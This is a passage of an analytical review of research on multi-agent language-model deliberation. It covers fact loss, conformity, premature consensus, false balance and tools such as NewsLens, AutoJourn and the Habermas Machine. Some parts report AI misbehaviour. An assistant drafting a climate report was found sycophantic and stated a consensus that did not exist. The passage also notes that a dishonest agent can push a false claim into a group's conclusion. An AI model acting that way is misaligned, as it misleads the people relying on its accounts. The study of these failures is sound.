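Sela concludes that models of this size either keep their whole position or give it all up. A joint account needs agents that can give up part of a position, as the minimum-wage agent did when it dropped its figure but kept its objection. Inkling did roughly the same when it accepted Terra's corrections, so the limitation may not apply to larger models. Sela did not test the council with leading models or compare it with one leading model playing all seven evaluators.

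### Values, or quirks of the models?

The extra disagreement in the AI Council is useful only if it reflects the values that the evaluators were supposed to represent. Three of the seven evaluators had the same instruction to put security first but behaved differently. On child welfare, the one running on Gemma 2 consistently voted for established methods, while the one running on Qwen2.5-Coder often drifted into arguments about performance. At least some of the diversity therefore came from the models. Sela also looked at pairs of values that ought to conflict, such as security and risk-taking. In both scenarios, only 34.3 per cent of these pairs disagreed while both sides reasoned faithfully.

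The comparison with a single model is also weak because Sela ran it only with Mistral 7B, whose reasoning was among the least faithful when it served as one of the seven. A better model might have produced more varied votes without any mixing. The agents arguing for the options also ran on different models in the two conditions, so the mixed council's evaluators read different debates from the single-model council's. A cleaner test would rotate the models through the roles and check whether votes followed the assigned values or the models. That would show whether the disagreement was about values or depended on which model played which role.

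*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary finding that when language models labelled transcripts of tutoring sessions, agreement between them depended more on which model did the labelling than on which expert role it played. Labelling transcripts is very different from ranking housing policies, but the result suggests that a role may change an agent's judgement less than its designer expects.

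More elaborate roles also have problems. In an example from *More Is Not More* (2026), agents had to explain why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. The model wrote about socialisation and insecurity when it had no character, but when given a detailed one, it described girls whose classmates call them "bossy" when they speak up. This sounds like first-hand experience, but a model wrote it, so no account should treat it as testimony.

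*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) based its agents' characters on real people's survey answers. The agents began with more varied views than human groups, at 27.7 on the study's scale compared with about 18.8. Discussion brought people closer together both on which considerations matter and on what to do, but it brought the agents closer only on the considerations. The study was a pilot with 60 deliberations and two models, but it shows that varied starting positions do not make agents respond to arguments as people do. Telling agents to be stubborn also keeps their positions apart, as *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found, but such disagreement is not evidence of the merits of either side.

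Mixing models can also make answers less accurate. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), a group of copies of Gemini, the best single model, estimated physical quantities more accurately than a group of different models. A designer might therefore use the best model to check facts and several models to look for objections.

The human experiments suggest a different way to assign positions. If several models give different default answers, each can defend its own, which is the nearest equivalent to a group whose members really disagree. The designer needs to assign one model to the opposing side only if all the models give the same answer.

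## What is lost when agents come to agree?

Models that each defend their own default answer may really disagree at first, but they have to settle on one text to write a joint account. They can reach a false compromise by dropping facts, splitting the difference or silencing dissent. Researchers have looked for all three in groups of AI agents, and psychologists were studying how groups of people overlook facts decades earlier.

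### The fact that only one member knows

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a kind of experiment called a hidden profile. The facts that everyone in a group has favour a wrong choice. The right choice becomes clear only when the members combine the facts that each holds alone, and they don't know which of their facts the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's hidden-facts task for AI agents resembles this experiment.

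*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes a task in which four members choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies; that East Town, beyond a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers; and that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and its walking trails are cut off by a mudslide. North Hill looks like the worst choice. But one member knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

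Li and colleagues gave three such tasks to groups of people and groups of GPT-4.1 agents.

| Correct choices | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped both, but both still did much worse than when everyone had all the facts. This is typical of people. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis found that groups talked much more about facts they had in common than about facts only one member had.

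Part of the reason may be that a fact known to more members has more chances to be mentioned. If each of four members independently has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one of them comes up 30 per cent of the time, and a fact known to all four comes up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

Li and colleagues then tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on 65 tasks. Groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. The best group, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent. Most of the tasks were ones that GPT-4.1 could usually solve with all the facts but hardly ever with only some of them, so the benchmark shows how badly groups can fail but doesn't measure how often real disputes have this structure.

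The agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent with GPT-4.1, and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under a milder rule, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong, then state the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. With this rule, accuracy was 80.0 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 72.7 per cent with Gemini.

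Instructing an agent to dissent was less dependable. In a separate test, one dissenter among four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6. A writing system should directly require agents to disclose the facts they hold, because a dissenter may not bring out the missing ones. The minimum-wage agents had no hidden profile at first because they read the same twelve studies, but one could arise once each agent searched for more evidence by itself.

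### Counting the facts that survive

Facts can also disappear after an agent has mentioned them. *The Deliberative Illusion* measures this with a procedure called DelibTrace:

1. GPT-5 splits the background to a case into atomic facts, which are short statements that someone could check separately. It merges those that overlap and drops the less important ones.
2. It marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone interprets or judges the case.
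3. It sorts the facts into four partial views of the case, which may overlap. Each agent receives one of these views and a position to hold, "yes" or "no".
4. Each agent writes an opening post that includes all its facts. In each of three rounds, it then reads other agents' latest messages and rewrites its own view in one paragraph.
5. After every round, GPT-5 lists the original facts that each message still contains.

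The cases were 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit that people had disagreed about, and 1,044 news stories. In some groups, every agent read what all the others wrote. In others, the agents formed a chain or a tree, and each read only what its neighbours wrote.

The measure of retention compares the facts held at the start, X, with the facts in the latest messages, Y:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

This is the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It can be calculated for one agent or for the pooled facts of the whole group.

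In one dilemma, a woman has repeatedly told her boyfriend to renew his passport before a holiday they have paid for. She plans to say nothing more and go alone if he misses the deadline. One agent, which had to argue that she was wrong, started with facts 1, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10. After two rounds, its message contained facts 5, 8 and 9. Of the seven facts that appear in either list, two appear in both, so its retention was 2/7, or 28.6 per cent. By the end, the agent had changed its position to say that she was not wrong, and its message no longer included when the passport had expired.

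The agent must have learned fact 8 from the others, and this lowered its score. Without that fact, its retention would have been 2/6, or 33.3 per cent. The individual score therefore penalises agents for sharing information, which discussion is supposed to encourage. The group score does not have this flaw, because it already counts every fact that any agent held at the start.

DelibTrace also measures how evenly the agents' positions are divided. If p is the share of agents that answer "yes", the stance entropy is:

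H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Four agents split two against two have an entropy of 1. If one changes sides, the entropy falls to 0.81, and if all four agree, it is 0.

This table gives the share of critical facts that still appeared in at least one agent's message after three rounds:

| | Ethics, all connected | Ethics, chain | News, all connected | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.3% |
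| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.9% |

With GPT-4.1, the stance entropy also fell from round to round, so the agents were agreeing more while mentioning fewer of the facts.

Specific facts were more likely to disappear than general ones. On a scale from 1 (fine detail) to 5 (broad summary), GPT-5 rated the surviving facts 2.73 on average and the lost ones 2.33. In the minimum-wage account, the finding that three of the four regions "were already losing jobs at that rate" might be replaced by a remark that the regional studies have limitations. Both agents could accept that remark, but the ministry would learn almost nothing from it.

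### Is a missing fact really lost?

DelibTrace counts a fact as lost if it is missing from the latest messages, even if an agent stated it clearly three rounds earlier. The average news story had about 16 facts, eight of them critical, and each agent had one paragraph to reply to the others. The agents saw only their own previous message and the other agents' latest ones, so they could not look back at the opening posts, where a drafter with the full transcript could still find almost all the facts. A designer can therefore avoid much of this loss by giving the drafter the whole transcript or, better, a list of facts that nobody may shorten.

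Rewriting accounts for only part of the losses. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their news posts three times without reading anyone else's, retention of critical facts fell by 19.2 percentage points, compared with 67.8 points when they discussed the stories. But an agent in a discussion has to fit its replies to others into the same paragraph as its facts, so lack of space may explain some of the difference. A test with longer replies would help settle this. GPT-4.1 also tends to write briefly. When asked for a short description of a news article, it wrote 87 words on average, while Qwen wrote 133 and Gemini 146.

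*The Deliberative Illusion* acknowledges that leaving things out is not always a fault, and sets no limit for acceptable loss. GPT-5 judged that the facts in the final messages would mislead someone about the original case for 64.5 per cent of the ethics cases and 58.4 per cent of the news stories. These figures are worrying, though they depend on one model's judgement of what counts as misleading.

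Another test used moral dilemmas on which people had agreed and which a single model judged correctly when given the full story. Groups of agents got 19.2 per cent of these wrong. This may have been because facts were lost, or because some agents were assigned the wrong verdict to defend at the start.

Telling agents to be stubborn preserved their disagreement but hardly affected how many facts they kept. A group that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8 per cent of the critical facts in news stories. That figure is between GPT-4.1's score and the other two models' scores, so mixing the models may itself have contributed little.

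### An agreement outside the opening range

When people split the difference, the result at least lies between their opening views. Standard mathematical models of opinion also keep everyone within the range of views they started with. In the simplest model, each person moves part of the way towards the average of their neighbours' opinions. In another, they are also drawn back towards their own first opinion. In both, if everyone starts between 40 and 60 per cent sure of a claim, nobody ever moves outside that range.

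Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* that language models often break this rule. They gave three copies of a model a list of symptoms and asked for the probability of various diseases. Over five rounds, each copy reread its own last answer and one neighbour's, then answered again. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B's probability for the correct diagnosis, COVID-19, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above any copy's opening estimate.

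To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu add a hidden anchor, an opinion towards which the agent keeps moving whatever its neighbour says. If x is the agent's present probability, n its neighbour's and b the anchor, the next probability is:

x + α(n − x) + β(b − x)

Here α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β is the strength of the anchor's. Suppose every agent starts at 0.60 and has an anchor at 0.95, and β is 0.34, about the average estimate for Llama. The neighbours exert no pull because they all agree, but each agent still moves to 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.35, or about 0.72, after one round, and to about 0.91 after five.

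In 77 per cent of Llama's runs, 23 per cent of Qwen3 32B's and 27 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's, at least one agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the opening range at some point in the discussion. All three are older open models, and each had only 30 runs on ten cases.

The evidence for the anchor is weaker than the evidence for the movement. When Pokharel and Dantu fitted their formula to some runs and used it to predict others, it clearly beat the standard models only for Llama, and it did much worse for gpt-oss. They also acknowledge that they inferred the anchor from the answers and never looked for it inside the model.

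Agents can reasonably move outside their opening range when they have different evidence to share. Two doctors who each think a diagnosis is 60 per cent likely, based on different tests, may be right to feel surer once they compare results. These agents, however, had all read the same symptoms. Llama moved the most and was the least accurate, ending with the right diagnosis in 43 per cent of its runs, compared with 57 per cent for each of the other models. An account that reported only the final figure could give readers a level of confidence that none of the agents held at first and that no new evidence supports.

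### Giving way to the majority

A dissenting agent can also give up an objection because the others disagree, without hearing a good reason. In the *Silent Dissent* experiment, three scripted peers all contradicted an agent's correct answer. Qwen3.5 4B gave in on 8 per cent of questions, Gemma 4 on 25 per cent, Qwen3.6 27B on 39 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B on 90 per cent. A single peer got an agent to switch at most 10 per cent of the time. Agents often kept traces of their original reasoning after switching, so a unanimous transcript may overstate how far they agree.

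But agents also change their answers for reasons other than deference. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five copies of GPT-4o hard multiple-choice questions and looked at the ones the copies disagreed on. When the copies had to reconsider without seeing each other's answers, they changed 37 per cent of their own. Of the answers they kept, 29.3 per cent changed to another copy's answer when the copies saw the others' choices without any reasons.

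Of those 960 switches, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 were from right to wrong, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another, so deference corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong. Newer models working alone changed their answers between 12 per cent of the time (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and 74 per cent (Qwen3-Plus), so an experiment without this control can't show how much of the switching is due to the other agents.

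Numbers mattered a great deal. In a further test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of four other agents gave GPT-4o the right answer:

| Agents giving the right answer | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

A lone agent that has noticed something important falls in the top half of this table, and its objection is the one that matters most to a joint account.

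Deferring to a better-informed agent can be sensible. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 3.1 8B changed 70 of its 90 answers to competition maths problems after an exchange, and its accuracy rose from 3 to 54 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, changed ten answers and improved from 70 to 72 per cent. But discussion can also lead stronger models into error. *The Cost of Consensus* describes 2025 work in which debate made answers less accurate over time, even when strong models outnumbered weak ones. In Jiang and colleagues' test of disagreement resolution, about four in ten of the agreements between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were wrong. A single dishonest agent can also get a false claim into a group's conclusion by exploiting the tendency to defer, even when the honest agents have the evidence against it.

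### Agreeing too soon

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. The subjects included medicine, finance, ethics and programming, and the agents ran on open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. A language model labelled the errors in each transcript. It identified premature consensus in 1,913 of the debates (59.6 per cent), meaning that agents agreed early or followed the majority without checking the answer independently.

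Agreeing too soon looks like a major cause of failure. Pitre and colleagues found it in 71 per cent of failed debates, but in only 20 per cent of a sample of successful ones on the same subjects. However, the instructions for labelling the failed debates were written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while those for the successful debates did not reveal the outcome. This may have widened the gap, because a reader who knows that a group was wrong will easily find that it agreed too soon.

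A smaller set of 304 debates, paired by question, gives a fairer comparison. Half of them reached the right answer and half the wrong one. The labelling model, which had no access to these outcomes, found premature consensus in 134 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong ones. Agreement without checking therefore seems to be common, but it is not a reliable sign that the answer is wrong. It is a fault in a joint account even when the answer is right, because readers cannot learn why the agents rejected the alternative.

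Pitre and colleagues also found that, across six sets of questions, the group overrode a correct minority of agents in 13.5 per cent of debates and adopted the minority's answer in 5.8 per cent. The gap was wider with seven agents instead of three (17.7 and 2.5 per cent), and wider still on ethics questions (28.8 and 1.9 per cent).

The agents' stated confidence rose as they talked, by 10.5 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 in those that ended with a right one. By the last round it averaged 89 per cent in the first group and 93 per cent in the second, so a reader could hardly have used it to tell wrong answers from right ones.

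Adding more agents, assigning them roles or using a supervisor made no significant difference to premature consensus. On two sets of questions that required several facts, giving agents access to retrieved documents made premature consensus less common and reduced their failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent.

Agreements between stronger models are still hard to judge from the outside. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debate, while another copy of Claude scored how closely they agreed. The score helped predict whether an answer was right on school maths problems, but was no help in telling right agreements from wrong ones on the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

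### Weak assignments and strong defaults

So many changes of position seem hard to reconcile with Qian's committees, which hardly ever left their first answers. One difference is that Qian's agents began with their default answers, whereas the agents in DelibTrace began with positions the researchers had assigned. Perhaps agents give up an assigned position more easily than a default answer, and what looks like persuasion is partly agents returning to what they would have said anyway.

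*The Deliberative Illusion* offers some support for this. It compared the majority position at the end of each discussion with the answer the same model gave when asked directly. They matched in 58.7 to 75.6 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the subject and who could read whose messages. A coin toss would match about half the time, so the groups tended towards the model's default answer, but only moderately. This doesn't prove that the default answer caused the result, because the model that answered directly had read the full background, and a group that shared all its facts might have reached the same answer on the evidence. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given how many facts the groups lost.

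Agents don't always keep their default answers, either. The Llama agents that gave in to three peers abandoned their own answers. They faced a unanimous majority on a factual question, while Qian's agents discussed opinions with one or two others that mostly shared their view. The models also differed.

Seeing its earlier answer can also make an agent less likely to give in. In *Silent Dissent*, Qwen3.5 4B gave in on 8 per cent of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89 per cent when it couldn't. This fits Qian's finding that models became much more certain of an answer once they could see that they had given it. Some apparent conviction may therefore be a habit of staying consistent with visible text. But the agents in DelibTrace could also see their previous messages, and they still changed their positions. Consistency alone wouldn't explain why assigned positions don't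 last as long as default ones.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would ask a model each question several times in different words and keep only the questions with a stable default answer. They would then give agents the same documents and randomly assign some to defend that answer and others to oppose it. Half the agents would discuss the question, while the rest would revise alone. The researchers would also need a second set of documents that favoured the other side, and would vary how many opponents each agent faced.

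If the model's default answer matters most, agents instructed to oppose it should switch far more often than agents instructed to defend it, whichever documents they read, and some should switch even when they revise alone. If the evidence matters more, the final answers should change with the documents. If agents are mainly deferring to others, their switches should depend on how many others disagree with them, regardless of the model's default.

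## Is the finished account more balanced and complete?

Judging whether an account is balanced and complete is harder than recording whether an agent switches from "yes" to "no". If a ministry asks for an account of the minimum wage, someone has to read several paragraphs and judge whether they treat both sides fairly and whether they leave out anything that matters. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, mostly for summaries of political news.

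### Counting points, words and attitudes

The most direct method is to list each side's main points and check how many of them are in the text. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, define two scores for a summary of one side's case:

Coverage = the side's main points in the summary / all of the side's main points

Faithfulness = the side's main points in the summary / all the points in the summary

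In one example, commentators say that Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has authoritarian tendencies, that a planned election police force threatens democracy, and that Florida is not the "freest state" when it restricts health, protest and education. A deliberately bad summary gets the first and third points right, but it reports that the commentators praised the police force and adds a point about Donald Trump that they never made. Its coverage is 2/3 because it includes two of the commentators' three points, and its faithfulness is 2/4 because two of its own four points are accurate. To test a joint account, someone could calculate both scores for each side and compare them.

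The result depends on who draws up the list of main points. For *The Deliberative Illusion*, three people judged which facts were critical to a case. Their judgements matched the study's labels about 77 per cent of the time, but their agreement with one another was only moderate, at 0.54.

Automatic scoring adds more error. Ri and colleagues built 370 summaries whose true scores they knew and tested how often various programs picked the better of two. A language model picked correctly 74 per cent of the time when it rated coverage, but only 54 per cent of the time when it rated faithfulness, barely better than guessing. AlignScore, a program designed to compare a text's claims with its source, was correct 77 per cent of the time on faithfulness.

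A text can include every point and still be slanted by its wording. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *NeuS*, distinguish a slanted choice of facts from a slanted choice of words. After a fatal shooting in Portland, one headline called the person who fired a "suspect" and the dead person a "protester", while another used "gunman" and "victim". To measure such wording, Lee and colleagues compare a summary with an expert's neutral summary of the same events. They set aside the words that appear in both, keep the first summary's remaining words that a published list rates as clearly positive or negative, and add up how emotionally arousing those words are. In a test on 50 pairs of summaries, the measure matched the majority view of three human raters about which summary was more biased 80 per cent of the time.

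An account of the minimum wage could score very well on this measure if its adjectives were mild, even if it left out the earlier job figures. The method also needs an expert's neutral summary for comparison, and a ministry that already had one would not need the agents.

Supporters of a view may care more about whether they recognise it in the text. Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, break this down into five questions: whether the summary gets the side's attitude right, whether it gets the subject of that attitude right, and whether it shows how strong the attitude is, how far people on that side agree with each other, and what their reasons are.

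One study used passages from The Flip Side, a website that summarises left-wing and right-wing views of American controversies. Six political science students rated 40 summaries of each side's view. GPT-4o's summaries scored higher than the website's own on all five questions, with by far the largest gap on the question about reasons, but they were also about twice as long. Automatic measures of the first three questions could not replace the students' ratings, because their correlation with those ratings ranged only from −0.10 to 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement.

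Some of the automatic measures may be politically biased. For most of the models Deas and McKeown tested, summaries of the left's view scored higher on two measures of coverage, and summaries of the right's view scored higher on two measures of faithfulness. Someone who used only one of these measures to check a joint account might find an imbalance that came from the measure rather than the account.

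The students judged whether a summary matched the passages. Asking committed supporters whether they accept the summary of their own view would be a harder test. But even if they all accepted it, that would show only that the summary describes the view correctly. People who believe the earth is flat could accept a good summary of that belief, even though the belief is false.

### When equal space misleads

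An account can do well on all these measures and still mislead its readers. Suppose twenty trials, with 60,000 patients in total, have tested whether a cholesterol drug affects memory. Eighteen found no effect. The other two, which had 300 patients between them, found slightly worse memory in people who took the drug. Each side of the debate makes three main points. One writer gives both sides the same space, and another writes mostly about the eighteen trials.

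| | Equal space | Unequal space |
|---|---|---|
| Words on "no effect" | 100 | 170 |
| Words on "harms memory" | 100 | 30 |
| Points covered for "no effect" | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Points covered for "harms memory" | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Loaded words | None | None |
| Says that the two trials had 0.5 per cent of the patients | No | Yes |

Anyone who compared how much coverage each side gets would prefer the first account, but its readers would probably think the evidence is evenly split. Allotting space in strict proportion to the evidence wouldn't work either, because the two small trials would get one word out of 200. The writer has to say how strong the evidence is on each side, and none of the measures above checks whether they did.

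Experiments on news readers suggest that this danger is real. In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy on vaccine safety perceptions and behavioral intentions*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) gave some people an article with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism. These readers were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

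Telling readers how many experts take each side may not prevent this. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told all participants how many members of an expert panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read comments from one expert on each side. They perceived less agreement among the experts than participants who saw only the count, and they distinguished less clearly between issues with and without a strong consensus.

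In the minimum-wage example, the agent's printed dissent is about as long as the account it objects to. This could lead readers to think that the evidence is more evenly divided than the account says, even though the account gives the number of studies on each side. A shorter dissent might help, or one placed in a note. This could be tested by asking readers afterwards how many of the twelve studies they think support each conclusion, and comparing their answers with the true number. The test would measure the text's effect on readers' beliefs, which matters more than how many words each side gets.

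### NewsLens and AutoJourn

Two systems from 2026 produce a text from opposed readings. In *NewsLens* (Bose, 2026), five agents examine one news article. A fact verifier lists the events it considers established and the claims it considers contested. A progressive analyst and a conservative analyst each describe how the article frames events and what it omits. Neither sees the other's work, so neither can influence the other. A fourth agent looks for propaganda techniques. A neutral summariser then reads all four reports and writes a short summary, with lists of what each analyst misses and what both miss.

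The fact verifier receives only the article and has no documents or search tool to check claims against, so "verified" means little more than that a small model rated the claim plausible. The system also cuts each article off at 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words, so some of the facts it reports as missing may come later in the article.

Bose ran NewsLens on 15 articles about Kashmir, Gaza, climate policy and the war in Ukraine, using Qwen2.5 3B, a very small model. No human readers rated the summaries. The main score measures how far apart the two analysts are:

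Divergence = 1 − (words that both analysts used / words that at least one of them used)

If one analyst writes "civilians suffered" and the other writes "non-combatants were harmed", the score is 1, the maximum, even though they have made the same point. The score also seems unstable. For one Al Jazeera article on Kashmir, it was 0.86 with Qwen and 0.22 with Mistral 7B, but the Mistral score rose to 0.86 when Bose reran the model without the propaganda detector. Chance variation between runs is a more likely explanation than Bose's view that the detector had moderated the analysts' differences, because, according to the paper, the analysts never see the detector's output.

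Bose considers the list of facts that both readings miss to be the most novel part. For an article about Indian strikes in Kashmir, the list contained independent verification of the casualty figures and the long-term prospects for a diplomatic solution. Both items appear in almost the same words in the worked example in the summariser's instructions, so the model may have copied them. A human reader might not have noticed the copying, because the items would fit nearly any report of an armed conflict.

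Bose argues that one model writing the analysis from a single prompt would hedge and mix up the two readings, but did not test this.

*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) starts from a discussion on Reddit. GPT-4o identifies the topics and writes several opinions that agree or disagree with a statement about each. It then summarises the two groups separately, merges the summaries and expands the result into a news article. Its instructions for the merger are to use neutral language and ensure that both perspectives are "equally represented", whatever the evidence for them. Given a Reddit discussion about vaccines and autism, AutoJourn could follow these instructions and produce an article like the one that misled Dixon and Clarke's readers.

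The tests provide little evidence about the merged text. Grammarly, a commercial writing checker, gave it an average score of 85.7, compared with 88.1 for the two summaries placed one after the other. The margins of error overlap, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that these scores measure only fluency. They describe a language-model judge that rates faithfulness, coverage and how distinct the two sides are, but they report no scores from it, and no people rated the summaries.

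Ghosh and colleagues do report how varied the opinions were. GPT-4o's opinions differed more in meaning when it wrote them without retrieved documents (0.466 and 0.478 on two sets of statements) than with documents (0.441 and 0.448). They therefore use the version without documents in their public demonstration. That is probably the wrong choice for a joint account, because a slightly less varied set of opinions that a reader can trace to sources is worth more than a wider set that comes only from the model.

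AutoJourn can also rewrite biased sentences. On a test set, an automatic detector found 91.5 per cent less bias after AutoJourn's best method had rewritten the sentences. In one article about trade between the United States and China, it changed "these contentious dynamics" to "these dynamics". This made the sentence calmer and less informative, and if the article had left out an important fact about the tariffs, the rewrite would not have restored it.

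### Thirteen climate scientists and an assistant

Neither system gave its text to people who knew the subject, but *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which experts rewrote an AI draft. Thirteen climate scientists spent five weeks in late 2025 assessing the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries heat through the Atlantic. Scientists disagree about whether it is already weakening and how close it may be to collapse.

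An assistant based on Google's Gemini proposed an outline, which the scientists revised. The assistant then expanded it into a draft, using a collection of about 1,660 papers. The scientists worked on the sections in groups, editing the text themselves or telling the assistant what to change, and approved the final report. They produced 104 versions in about 46.5 hours of combined working time. They estimated that a comparable report would normally take 100 to 200 hours.

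To find out how much of the draft survived, Buck and colleagues matched its sentences with those of the final report.

| | AI draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 131 | 288 |
| Sentences with a counterpart in the other version | 123 (93.9%) | 120 (41.7%) |
| Sentences without one | 8 (6.1%) | 168 (58.3%) |

Nearly all of the draft survived by this measure, but the measure counts two sentences as a match if they share a theme, even when they make different claims. It appears to count the draft's sentence "The scientific community has achieved consensus that the AMOC is weakening" as retained, although the corresponding sentence in the final report says only that several lines of evidence suggest the AMOC "may have weakened relative to the mid-20th century". The 58.3 per cent is also not quite the share that people wrote, because the assistant carried out about 80 per cent of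 the revisions and may have worded many of the new sentences on the scientists' instructions.

The corrections are more informative than the percentages. Besides removing the false claim of consensus, the scientists changed a statement of "Medium Confidence" that the AMOC had weakened since the pre-industrial era. The final version says that direct observations confirm a weakening in the early 21st century, but that there is low confidence in attributing a long-term decline solely to human influence. The draft had treated whether the currents have weakened and why as one question, though the two need different answers. The scientists also added measurements the assistant had left out, of heat exchange between air and sea and of the water itself, which suggest the circulation has been more stable than earlier work implied. Buck and colleagues write that the assistant "seemed to smooth over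 conflicts" that the experts kept in.

An opponent ought to catch these errors. An agent assigned to argue that the AMOC is stable would have had good reason to look for the missing measurements and to object to the word "consensus". This study can't show whether it would have succeeded, because the scientists worked with a single assistant. Eight of the thirteen scientists also reported that the assistant was sycophantic, and Buck and colleagues observed this particularly when people pushed it hard.

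None of the scientists fully trusted the assistant, and four did not trust it at all. Eight were satisfied with the finished report. These ratings deserve some caution because the scientists were judging their own work and co-authored the paper with Google DeepMind employees. No second group wrote a report without AI, and no outside experts compared the draft with the final version. Still, the value of the corrections does not depend on the ratings. The draft claimed a consensus that the scientists said did not exist, and a reader without their knowledge would have had little reason to doubt it.

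### A text that both sides accept

The largest body of evidence on acceptance comes from the Habermas Machine, a system that mediates between people and is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. A second predicts how each person would rank them, and the system uses these predictions to simulate an election. The group members then rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the machine writes new versions that take account of their criticisms.

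In 75 groups, a sixth person acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement that the others preferred. The members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

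The members were also asked which text best expressed their present view. In 66.6 per cent of rounds, they chose the group's final statement over the opinion they had written themselves, and in 60.3 per cent they reported no change of view. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so in at least a quarter of rounds someone whose view had not changed still preferred the group's wording. This is the closest thing to a test of whether people on different sides recognise their own view in a shared text, and the machine's statements did rather well on it.

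The statements included minority views. On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority view, and that view had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements, by a measure based on the meaning of the texts. Its weight rose to 36 per cent after the members' criticisms. The groups also became less divided, while other groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not.

None of this shows that the statements were true. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine cannot check facts and may produce an ill-informed statement from ill-informed opinions. Ninety-six per cent of the group statements fell within the range of the members' opinions on the scale from agreement to disagreement. If the evidence supports a position outside that range, the process is unlikely to reach it.

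Two hundred people, chosen to represent the British population, used the machine in a virtual citizens' assembly that discussed the minimum wage among other topics. Support for raising the wage increased from 77 to 85 per cent, though the statistical evidence for this shift was fairly weak. The assembly had no stage for expert testimony or fact-finding, so a ministry could learn from it what people would accept after discussion, but not how many jobs a higher wage would eliminate.

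Later work raises some doubts about acceptance as a goal. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the machine might produce short, bland statements if much larger groups had to approve them. The small groups got informative statements, but it is easier to write something specific that five people will accept than something a thousand will. Text written for AI agents could also turn out bland if the drafter's only aim is that none of them rejects it.

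*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects to the Habermas Machine's voting rule because it uses only the order of people's preferences. If three members of a group slightly prefer statement A to statement B, while the other two could live with B but find A unacceptable, the rule selects A. The paper argues for a rule that guarantees minorities some influence in every case. The minority's extra weight in the revised statements is encouraging, but it is an average, so it doesn't guarantee the minority influence in any particular case. A veto backed by evidence, like the one in the minimum-wage example, would give a minority of AI agents that kind of guarantee.

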